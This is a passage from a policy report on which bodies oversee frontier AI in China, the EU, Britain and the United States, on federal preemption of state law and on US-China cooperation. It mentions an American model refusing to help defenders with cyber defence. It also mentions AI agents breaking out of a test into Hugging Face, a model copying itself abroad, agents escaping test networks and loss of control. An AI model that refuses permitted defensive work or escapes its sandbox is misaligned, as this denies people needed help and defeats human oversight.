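| UK AI Security Institute | Testing and research | £50 million a year and over 100 staff at the start | By agreement | None |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Testing and voluntary standards | $100 million a year proposed in a draft bill | By agreement | None |

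### China's ministries

The Cyberspace Administration has the firmest hold on Chinese developers because in practice they cannot launch a public chatbot until it accepts their filing. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's propaganda department, which helps explain why the filing tests concentrate on content. At least seven other bodies have a share in AI policy:

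| Body | Main field | Role in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Industry ministry | Industrial policy and technical standards | Oversees institutes that test models |
| Science ministry | Research and innovation | Funds research and has represented China at AI safety meetings |
| Commerce ministry | Trade | Proposed export licences for model weights |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planning | Coordinates investment and plans for an AI law |
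| Ministry of Public Security | Cybercrime and network security | Regulates the security of companies' networks |
| Ministry of State Security | Intelligence | Assesses threats to the state |
| TC260 | Cybersecurity standards | Writes the filing tests and, with its AI safety working group, other safety standards |

The lead role in AI policy has passed from one body to another as the leadership's priorities changed. According to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), the science ministry coordinated the national AI plan of 2017, when the aim was rapid growth. The Cyberspace Administration took over around 2020, after party leaders began to worry that recommendation algorithms were deciding what hundreds of millions of people read and watched. The planning agency gained influence when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and the Chinese economy weakened. It was the second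 of seven agencies to sign the 2023 rules on generative AI, and the order of signatures is one measure of rank in the Chinese bureaucracy.

In July 2025, Singer and Sheehan left open which agency would lead next. The planning agency now looks like the strongest candidate, since in November 2026 one of its officials announced plans for a comprehensive AI law. But its AI work has mostly concerned data centres and industrial policy, so it would have to get knowledge of dangerous capabilities from elsewhere.

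The Asia Society considers the fragmentation deliberate. Xi Jinping has divided responsibility for AI among several senior leaders. Cai Qi, his chief of staff, oversees the Cyberspace Administration, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang oversees planning and science, and Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing oversees industry. This prevents any one official from controlling AI policy, but agreements among ministries may have to go up to Xi.

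If a company found that its unreleased model could take over a hospital's network, it would have no obvious agency to report this to. The filing rules don't cover internal models. The public security ministry might treat the finding as a hacking risk, the state security ministry as a threat to the country, and the industry ministry as a technical fault. Each would have a reason to act, but none has a clear duty to test the model.

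Several Chinese institutes could do the testing. But according to the Asia Society, they don't appear to work as closely with developers as CAISI does with American ones, or to have the links with security agencies that they would need to test models under classified conditions.

TC260 partly makes up for this by turning the regulator's aims into technical documents. In September 2025, Geopolitechs argued that the Cyberspace Administration had become cautious about new binding rules and was maintaining its influence through TC260's yearly safety framework. The regulator has since issued binding rules on AI companions, but the description still fits its approach to frontier risks.

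### The China AI Safety and Development Association

China also has a self-described counterpart to the British and American testing institutes, though it does very different work. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs its origins. After Britain and the United States announced their institutes in November 2023, some Chinese scientists wanted one for China, and several said so at a Beijing conference in June 2024. A month later, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety, without specifying which risks it should cover.

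Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. The association debuted in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI summit. It brought existing institutions together in a network, so the government did not have to choose between the competing groups.

Its members include:

- the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University;
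- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute;
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence;
- Shanghai AI Laboratory;
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology;
- the China Center for Information Industry Development.

The last of these is a surprising choice because it has done little work on AI. It belongs to the industry ministry and supports more than twenty industry bodies, so Singer and colleagues suggest that it may handle administration or represent industry's interests. Tsinghua is at the centre of the network, which uses the university's address and telephone number. Several of the people most closely involved, including Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, have warned publicly about catastrophic risks.

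The association has no regulatory power because its founders designed it mainly to represent China abroad and advise the government. In June 2025 it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its website seemed to be only in English. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, wrote that it had government support, but it was unclear which ministry backed it. Some members test models, but the association itself does not. This arrangement let China join discussions among safety institutes without imposing tests on its companies.

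The association may lose even its foreign role, which Geopolitechs predicted a new international AI organisation led by China would take over. Its main domestic value is therefore probably the standing it gives its members, which they can use to press ministries for stricter rules.

### One Chinese regulator or several

Some Chinese scholars want a single authority. The model law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would create a National AI Office, so that developers would deal with one regulator on most questions. The proposal is a response to a common complaint about overlapping oversight, described in Chinese as "nine dragons managing the water" (九龙治水).

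The case for keeping ministries in charge is strongest when the rules concern how AI is used. Health officials understand hospitals and transport officials understand cars, and a new office would have to learn about both. This fits Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin's argument for separate rules in each sector. Existing bodies also have local branches. The Cyberspace Administration's local offices already test services, and a new regulator would need years to build anything similar.

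A new public body may also struggle to get information from companies. China established the National Data Administration in 2023, partly to open up data that large technology companies keep to themselves. The Asia Society reports that early attempts to inventory that data met resistance. A National AI Office would seek test results and security records, which developers guard at least as closely.

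These objections have less force against an office that deals only with frontier models. No sector ministry has experience with general-purpose models that have not yet been put to a particular use, and few companies train such models. A small office with a right to inspect them would take little authority away from the ministries. An office inside the Cyberspace Administration could start sooner, but it would have to compete for attention with that agency's work on content.

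### The EU's AI Office

The European Commission supervises general-purpose models across the EU through its AI Office, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems. Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

The office has a panel of independent scientists who can warn it about a model. If the panel found that a model could carry out the attack on a hospital network, the office would first demand the developer's documents and test results. If these were insufficient, it could evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, with access through a programming interface or to the source code. The Commission could then require the developer to reduce the risk and, if necessary, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

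The Commission can also fine a developer that supplies misleading information or refuses access for an evaluation. This makes the AI Office much stronger than its British and American counterparts, because a developer cannot decline a test to avoid a bad result.

By early December 2026, the Commission's enforcement powers were four months old, too new for a contested fine to have gone through the European courts. Nobody therefore knows how much evidence judges will require before they let the Commission withdraw a model over a harm that has not happened. Meanwhile, the AI Office can learn a good deal from the frameworks and model reports that signatories of the code of practice send it.

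Staffing is a weakness. The Commission reported more than 125 staff in 2025, but they also promote AI research and its use in industry, and only one unit specialises in AI safety. Politics may also make oversight difficult, because most of the leading developers are American and a decision to withdraw a model could become part of a trade dispute that other Commission departments are trying to settle.

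### Britain's institute without a statute

Britain started with a stronger testing body but has far weaker laws. According to Singer and colleagues, its institute began with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. The institute still needs a developer's consent to test a model.

Other British regulators cover data protection, medicines, broadcasting and finance. They can act when someone uses AI in their field, but none is responsible for supervising the development of frontier models. In July 2024 the government said it would seek to legislate for the most powerful models, but its AI update of September 2026 still listed no such bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

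Making the institute the regulator would be the quickest way to combine expertise with authority. But developers now share unreleased models and awkward findings partly because the institute can't punish them. They might share less with a regulator, so a statute would have to give it a right of access. Parliament could instead keep testing and punishment separate, as Britain does in aviation, where one body investigates accidents and another regulates airlines. The regulator would then use the institute's findings but make its own decisions.

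### The American testing centre and the states

CAISI has the same weakness as the British institute and much less political protection. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started, because he had worked for Anthropic. The Commerce Department then chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. Burns's removal makes recruitment harder, since many people who understand frontier models have worked for a company that builds them.

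Other agencies also want the work. The Office of the National Cyber Director helped draft the June 2026 executive order on testing and sought the leading role. The Asia Society considers the office a poor fit because its job is to defend networks. The National Security Agency has more technical skill and influence, but it is an intelligence agency with offensive as well as defensive cyber missions.

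That month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed strengthening CAISI in a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, the draft would establish the centre in law, give it $100 million a year for three years and let it pay technical experts more.

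If CAISI spent half of that money on specialists at $400,000 a year each, it could employ 125. They could complete about 130 studies a year as large as METR's at Anthropic, nearly three times the 45 needed in the earlier example. But CAISI's authority would expire after three years, and few senior researchers would leave a secure job for an agency that might soon close.

In the United States, the states have imposed binding duties on developers ahead of the federal government. In California, New York and Illinois, developers answer mainly to attorneys general, emergency agencies and, in New York, an office in the financial regulator. These bodies can investigate and sue, but testing models is very different from their usual work.

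Federal pressure has stopped a bill in at least one other state. Utah's HB 286, sponsored by the Republican Doug Fiefia, would have required safety plans and incident reports from large developers. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it cleared a state House committee without dissent. The White House then told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the senate. Fiefia later defeated a sitting state senator in a primary, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

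### The fight over preemption

Preemption, in which federal rules displace state ones, would determine how much of this work the states keep. Companies want it because they sell the same model in all 50 states. In *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Broadband Breakfast cites an industry association's count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. That count covers AI laws of every kind, and very few set duties for frontier developers. The association also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but most of the saving depends on its assumption that AI would spread faster.

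Congress has so far refused to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on them from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump tried to act without Congress. He ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules already displace conflicting state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to preempt state law. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but the threat of a lawsuit or of losing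 money may discourage a legislature from passing one.

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have placed a three-year freeze on state laws on the development of AI models. In a joint letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the freeze. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia, who signed the letter, later called three years "a lifetime in AI". The sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July.

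Section 9(b) of that bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws, regulate the companies and people who use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, though a court might read "new" as leaving existing laws in force.

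On 19 November Trahan's office released a revised summary in which the federal rules would be a minimum rather than a maximum, so any state could keep or pass stricter ones. If the federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, as the June draft did, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, which it probably could not do under the July version.

A federal floor would preserve states' ability to respond to new dangers, but it would take away most of what companies hoped to gain, because they would still have to follow the strictest state's law. It would also cause disputes about which law is stricter. For example, a state might require reports within 72 hours but only when someone is injured, while the federal law covers more incidents and allows more time. Congress could reduce these disputes by having courts compare individual duties, so that the shorter deadline and the wider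 definition both apply. The full text of the revised bill was not public at the end of November.

The midterm elections made the floor more likely to pass the House, but the president could still veto it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats at 259 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Obernolte had not accepted the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

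Authority over AI also overlaps within Congress. The House sent the *FRONTIER Act* to two committees (LegiScan, 2026). A special panel could bring AI issues under one body, but Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions.

The elections may change more in the states. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments and won attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Under the July bill, attorneys general who chose to take part would receive incident reports and could sue developers under federal law. States could therefore still help enforce federal law even if they lost the power to write their own rules. None of the three speakers on the panel that Keith covered in December expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

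### A new agency or an existing one

An existing agency can start sooner because it already has lawyers, offices and a budget. A new one may take years to set up, and companies will keep releasing models in the meantime. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, questioned at the December panel whether existing American agencies have the expertise and coordination to oversee developers. A new agency would face the same shortage of experts, though it could design its job descriptions and pay scales to suit them.

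Either kind of regulator can be captured by the industry it oversees. An agency that deals with only five or ten companies will hire from them, depend on them for information and hear their arguments every day. An existing department with a wider field is less dependent on any one industry, but it may have a conflict of interest if it is also supposed to promote the industry it regulates. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate commission. China's planning agency and the US Commerce Department have comparable conflicts over AI.

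The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary for AI security inside the Commerce Department. This official would write the rules, receive incident reports and keep the register of developers. Only the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding of danger. If the developer challenged an order, the secretary would have to justify it. Violating an emergency order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

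The secretary would be the only federal official who could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophe. This would settle who decides, which is valuable in an emergency. But if the secretary hesitated because of pressure from a company or the White House, no other agency could step in on that ground.

The June draft would have had CAISI license the private organisations that check developers. The July bill gives that job to the under secretary, and the July summary does not mention CAISI. Unless the under secretary also gets CAISI's testers, the change would further separate expertise from authority, which a new office ought to bring together.

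### Licensed private regulators

Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield set out the theory of private regulation in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). In their model, the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each developer must buy oversight from one of these regulators, which compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government supervises the regulators and can withdraw their licences.

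The main advantages of private regulators are expertise and speed. They can match the salaries of AI companies and change their tests within days of a new discovery, while an agency may need months to amend a rule. The state also has to supervise only a few regulators instead of testing every model itself.

The FRONTIER Act uses a version of this idea for the largest companies, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization" with access to its unredacted records at any time. The verifier would go further than the Illinois audit by judging whether the developer's safeguards are good enough. Under the bill's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it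 to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

That standard is hard to apply because the verifier would have to weigh years of useful service against a small and uncertain chance of mass death. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree, and a developer would prefer the more optimistic one.

The small market makes this worse. If five companies met the threshold and three verifiers shared them equally, losing one client would take away 60% of a verifier's business on average. The bill would have Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, report every year on whether verifiers are independent of the industry. These reports might reveal capture but would not remove its cause. The under secretary could assign verifiers, as a state could assign auditors, but developers could then no longer reward good work by switching verifiers.

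Europe's experience with medical devices shows that private certifiers can miss fraud. Manufacturers there choose and pay the private bodies that certify many devices. One of these bodies, TÜV Rheinland, certified the quality system of PIP, a French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone. It visited the factory eight times over about ten years, always with notice, and did not inspect the company's business records. French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010. An AI verifier that relied on arranged visits and selected documents could miss just as much. The right to unredacted records at any time is therefore one of the better parts of the American bill.

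Private regulation also requires experts in government. They have to decide who deserves a licence, notice when a verifier's tests have become too easy and assess urgent referrals within days. A critic of the June draft told the Washington Examiner, in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, that the law would be "just words on paper" without federal workers to pursue it.

Licensed verifiers are therefore more useful as an addition to a public agency than as a substitute for one. They could continuously check models inside companies, which no government has enough staff to do. The agency would still decide whether to stop a model, and its own staff would repeat some of the verifiers' tests without telling them in advance which ones. If the agency regularly found worse results than a verifier had reported, it would have grounds to withdraw that verifier's licence.

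## Regulating at home while other countries do not

A common objection to all the duties described so far is that they bind one country's developers and leave their foreign rivals free. In full, the argument has four premises:

1. Binding safety rules slow the developers that must follow them.
2. Developers in the rival country do not slow down.
3. The regulating country therefore falls behind, which is dangerous or very costly.
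4. The rival builds the same dangerous models anyway, so the world is no safer.

The conclusion is that a country should not regulate its frontier developers until its rival does.

In the United States, the argument against regulating alone is about leadership in AI. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) quotes Vice President JD Vance as saying that "the AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". President Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

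In the Chinese version of this argument, falling behind is itself a security risk. Zhang Linghan titled an article on the Interim Measures of July 2023 "failure to develop is the greatest insecurity" (不发展是最大的不安全). But her group published its draft AI law less than a year later, so she evidently sees the slogan as a reason to keep rules narrow rather than to have none.

### Whether rules slow developers

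How much a rule slows a developer depends on which work it interrupts. Suppose a company releases four models a year and must wait 30 days before each release, the longest period in the American executive order on testing. If its staff can train the next model during the wait, each model comes out 30 days late, but development continues at the same pace, so the company is still only 30 days behind after three years. If the rule stops all work during each wait, the company loses 120 days a year and is almost a year behind after three years. The race argument is therefore much stronger against requiring a permit for every training run than against requiring a test before release.

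China has the longest record of requiring approval before a launch. Angela Zhang (2024) reports in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that 11 companies had permission to launch two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect. By January 2024 the regulator had accepted more than 40 models and applications. Robin Li, the founder of Baidu, counted 238 large models in China at that time, but the difference doesn't show how many were awaiting approval, because models used only by businesses or researchers don't need to be filed.

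In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI governance, argues that regulation has not stopped Chinese developers from keeping up and sometimes leading. DeepSeek-V3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were all released under the filing rules. This is good evidence that a country can require approval and still have a strong industry, but it does not show whether those models would have been released sooner without the rules. The evidence is also limited to content tests, which cost different amounts from tests of whether a model can attack a network.

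Content rules also burden developers in a way that a test for dangerous capabilities would not. Developers have to teach a chatbot to avoid politically sensitive subjects, and Angela Zhang points out that this is harder if they trained it on uncensored text. Many developers rely partly on foreign data because good Chinese-language text is scarce.

### Chips, capital and what nobody can measure yet

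Chinese developers also face obstacles unrelated to safety rules. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, practitioners told Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society that Huawei's AI chips were roughly two generations behind the leading foreign ones. Developers still train most frontier models on advanced Nvidia-class hardware, which they access through partners outside China. Adapting models to Chinese chips also takes engineers' time.

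Money is another constraint. According to Graylin and colleagues, chatbots and other text services earn little in China. Investors also remember the government's regulatory campaign against large technology companies from 2020 to 2022, which wiped more than $1 trillion off the companies' market value. That campaign concerned matters such as finance and competition, so it is poor evidence about the cost of AI safety rules.

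If a Chinese model appears six months after an equally capable American one, chips, funding, data and regulation could each explain part of the gap. A fairer comparison would be between one company's public services, which require a filing, and its business services, which don't. Both depend on the same chips and investors, so a consistent difference in launch dates would be better evidence of how much the filing rules delay releases.

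Data on the effects of frontier AI rules are still missing because the American state laws and the European Commission's enforcement powers are so new. Legislators can expect evidence on compliance costs and delays within a few years, well before evidence on benefits, because catastrophes that the rules prevent cannot be observed directly.

Several Chinese developers told Graylin that American chip controls weaken safety work, because a company short of computing power is more likely to test less thoroughly. That is plausible, but the developers have a reason to say it, since they want the controls lifted. A shortage of chips also doesn't explain why a company would withhold the results of tests it has already run.

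### China's strategic leniency

The claim that the rival does not slow down is half right about China. Angela Zhang wrote in 2024 that it was the only country to require a licence before the launch of some generative AI services. But she argues that the main effect of the rules was to encourage the industry, because they told investors and officials that the leadership wanted growth. Much of her evidence comes from how regulators softened the Interim Measures between the draft and the final text:

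| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | No clear exemption for internal and business use | Services offered to the public |
| Accuracy | Providers must ensure that output is true | Providers must take appropriate measures |
| Illegal output | Retrain the model within three months | No deadline |
| Users who break the rules | Suspend or end their service | A warning or limited functions may be enough |

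She also found no case up to early 2024 in which the authorities had used these laws to hold an AI company liable for an infringement. Lawyers and scholars told her in December 2023 that many companies now only had to register with a local office. Their comments may partly refer to the lighter procedure for products built on a model someone else has filed, so they are weaker evidence that developers of new models had an easier time.

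Angela Zhang attributes the Chinese government's leniency to its position as an investor in the AI industry, a supplier to it and a customer of it. She thinks American chip controls made the government even less willing to regulate strictly. If she is right, the two versions of the race argument reinforce each other, because American efforts to stay ahead give Beijing a reason to be lenient, which in turn gives Washington a reason to avoid rules of its own.

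She expects the policy to give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over European and American ones, but warns of regulatory lag. Chinese officials answer to their superiors, so they tend to be lenient while the leadership wants growth. Once it signals alarm, they tend to act together. The government would probably respond forcefully to a clear danger, but by then the harm might be hard to reverse. She compares this with the government's handling of Covid-19, the 2021 energy shortage and the property market.

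Her account is nearly three years old. Enforcement has since become stricter for harms the public can see, as the 2026 campaign against non-compliant AI products and the rules on AI companions show. Her description still holds for frontier risks, because no Chinese rule requires developers to test for them before release. Americans who want to copy this leniency for its advantage would also have to accept the risk of lag.

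### How much a lead is worth

ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026), an exchange among China specialists, cites a finding from Stanford's AI Index that American companies have a narrow lead. One participant thinks the gap in capability is widening and that Chinese developers still take their idea of the frontier from Silicon Valley. Another objects to speaking of a single race, because the two countries lead in different applications and a small advantage on one measure may make no practical difference.

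Their disagreement depends partly on what they expect AI to become. If the first country to build a vastly superhuman system could dominate all others, a three-month delay might be decisive. If AI spreads through the economy more as electricity and computers did, a country that gets a model three months late loses three months of some benefits. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese laboratories mostly expect the second future. The laboratories define artificial general intelligence as a system "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several.

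National security is the best reason to care about a short lead, because the two states compete most directly in cyber operations and weapons. A rule that stops training would delay these uses along with public release. But a rule on public release alone need not delay them, because a developer can give its own government a model while the public version waits for approval.

### Domestic risk as a sufficient reason

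Domestic rules can make the world safer even if other countries do not regulate, contrary to the last premise of the race argument. Suppose that developers in each of two countries have a 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe that harms both. The combined risk is about 4%. If only one country adopts rules that halve the risk from its own developers, the total falls to about 3%. The rules fail to help only if they also raise the risk from the other country's developers to at least 3%, for instance because those developers take over the market and become more careless.

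How much this happens depends on the type of harm. Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, whom Angela Zhang quotes, wrote that global AI governance is only as good as the worst-governed country, company or technology. They are largely right about deliberate misuse. If a criminal cannot get a dangerous model from an American company but can download a Chinese one, the American rule does little except give defenders more time.

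Domestic rules may prevent accidents at a country's own developers even if other countries do not regulate. American rules on how developers isolate their tests might have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face during a test, while stricter rules in China could not have. According to Loke, defenders responding to the break-in used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 after an American model refused to help with cyber defence.

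A government can justify rules on test security, theft of model weights and internal use on the grounds that they protect its own population, whatever other countries do. The same reasoning applies in China, where officials would be blamed for a catastrophe that a Chinese company caused. The argument is weaker for limits on open weights, because such limits lose much of their value once an equally capable foreign model is available.

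### Whether domestic rules make offers of cooperation credible

Another argument for acting first is that binding rules at home make a country's diplomacy more believable. Any government can easily give a speech in favour of AI safety, but one that is indifferent to safety would be less willing to pass a law that makes its own companies test their models and delay some releases. Foreign officials can also read the law and check whether companies comply.

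Angela Zhang's work on Chinese law supports this reasoning. Several ministries must agree before a law passes, so its adoption is better evidence of what the leadership wants than one ministry's statement. In the 2018–2020 trade dispute, American negotiators pressed China to change its national laws for this reason. Courts and agencies at many levels apply a national law, which makes it harder for the government to break its commitments. By this standard, a Chinese AI law with duties on dangerous capabilities would be a far stronger signal than TC260's voluntary framework or the commitments that 17 companies signed in 2024.

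American offers have the same weakness. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI when he returned to office, and the current testing arrangement is voluntary. People Graylin met in Shanghai were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep an agreement.

Many Western observers doubt that China's safety effort goes much beyond talk. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) concludes that China puts development and growth ahead of frontier safety. When the China AI Safety and Development Association reissued the company commitments in July 2025, DeepSeek was absent. Critics cited in ChinaFile expect Beijing to use talks as cover for complaints about export controls. At the only earlier round of government talks, in Geneva in 2024, Foreign Ministry officials rather than technical experts led the Chinese delegation, and the meeting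 made little progress.

These doubts have reasonable replies. Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested models for frontier risks with Inspect, the British institute's evaluation software. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a growing similarity between its results and British and American work. In late 2024 the Chinese and American presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so talks can produce at least a limited commitment.

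Paul Triolo, who also attended the Shanghai conference, thinks the Chinese safety community now deserves to be taken seriously. But he found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory can demand unreleased models from other companies, or that its findings affect the regulator's decisions. This is the most important gap. The filing system shows that the Chinese state can make companies test their models before launch, so the lack of a similar requirement to test for weapons risks or loss of control reflects its priorities more than its abilities. If Beijing added that requirement, the sceptics' case would be much weaker.

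### What the two countries' documents have in common

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for common ground between China and the United States in documents written for domestic audiences. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including regulations, standards, party documents, two scholarly drafts of a Chinese AI law, and company papers.

Researchers read each document in its original language and marked passages about particular risks or methods of governance, using categories adapted from the AGORA database. This produced 430 quotations, 241 Chinese and 189 American. Two authors independently judged how much the countries agreed on each subject and settled their differences by discussion. They rated agreement "strong" when most or all of the material agreed, and "moderate" when there was some agreement alongside important differences.

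| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; lack of robustness; systems nobody can explain | Model evaluations; adversarial testing; external audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
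| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; liability; controls on data and computing; pilot projects |

Chinese and American documents agree most on the subjects that matter least for frontier regulation, such as reliable products and consultation, which hardly anyone opposes. On harder subjects, they differ widely under the same headings. Both call for evaluations, but the American ones were meant to test whether a model makes it easier to build a weapon, while a Chinese benchmark listed hazardous chemicals as prohibited content, alongside gambling and pornography. Both mention registration, but the American duty began at 10^26 FLOP, while the Chinese one depends on whether a service can influence public opinion.

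The American half of the comparison is out of date. Federal executive bodies supplied 161 of the 189 American quotations (85%), and many came from the revoked Biden order. The study excluded state laws, which are now the main binding American rules for frontier developers. It also did not formally measure how consistently its researchers coded the passages. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that officials may not apply the documents as written, and that talks would not necessarily be most useful in areas of common ground.

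Their recommendations have lasted better than their data. They proposed government talks on testing for security risks and on keeping advanced models away from non-state groups, and separate technical talks on the safety of commercial products.

### Linking two domestic systems

The governments have since agreed to discuss some of this. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly the same except that the Chinese one uses the term "AI". In both, the governments promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents.

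On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The presidents were due to continue the dialogue in Shenzhen the following week. Exchanging practices doesn't require either country to change its laws, and it could still be useful. For example, American testers could explain how they prevent AI agents from escaping a test network.

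The incident channel depends much more on domestic rules, because a government can pass on only what it knows. No American statute requires developers to report AI incidents to the federal government, and California's reports go to a state office. China's incident reporting guidelines are voluntary and barely cover frontier risks. A model in one country could copy itself to servers in the other without either government learning of it in time. A domestic reporting duty would therefore improve the channel even if only one country adopted it.

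The two sides would also need to agree on what counts as an incident. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article from the Geneva security institute GCSP, proposes a common definition that includes stolen model weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks and significant loss of control, with reports due within about 72 hours. The article overstates how closely the two systems already align, since it describes Shanghai AI Laboratory's voluntary framework as requiring tests before release. Graylin expects Chinese officials to give little support to proposals about loss of control, and thinks proposals about criminals and terrorists have a better chance. A channel could start with cyberattacks and add other incidents later.

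The closest link would be mutual recognition, in which each country accepts the other's test results so that a developer does not have to repeat the same test for both. The EU and the United States do this for inspections of medicine factories, after assessing each other's inspectors. At a session in Shanghai that Graylin attended, speakers argued that countries can cooperate like this without adopting the same laws, if they share test suites and a vocabulary for incidents. They cited the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies accepted common signals and procedures while remaining adversaries.

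So far there is almost nothing to recognise for frontier risks, because neither government requires a model to pass a test for them before release. Chinese testers also could not use the American benchmark for cyberattacks because it is secret, and publishing such tests would let developers train their models to pass them. American sanctions are another obstacle. AI Frontiers reports that in 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of China's safety association, on a trade blacklist, which may discourage American researchers even from permitted contact.

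If each country could repeat some of the other's tests, it would not have to take the results on trust. If 10 of 100 reported results were false, a country that repeated 20 chosen at random would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one false result. American evaluators can already do this without permission for Chinese models with published weights, but Chinese evaluators cannot do the same for closed American models. According to ChinaFile, Chinese officials asked for access to Mythos Preview and did not get it. An agreement would have to correct this imbalance, perhaps by letting a third country's institute run the shared tests on closed models from both countries.
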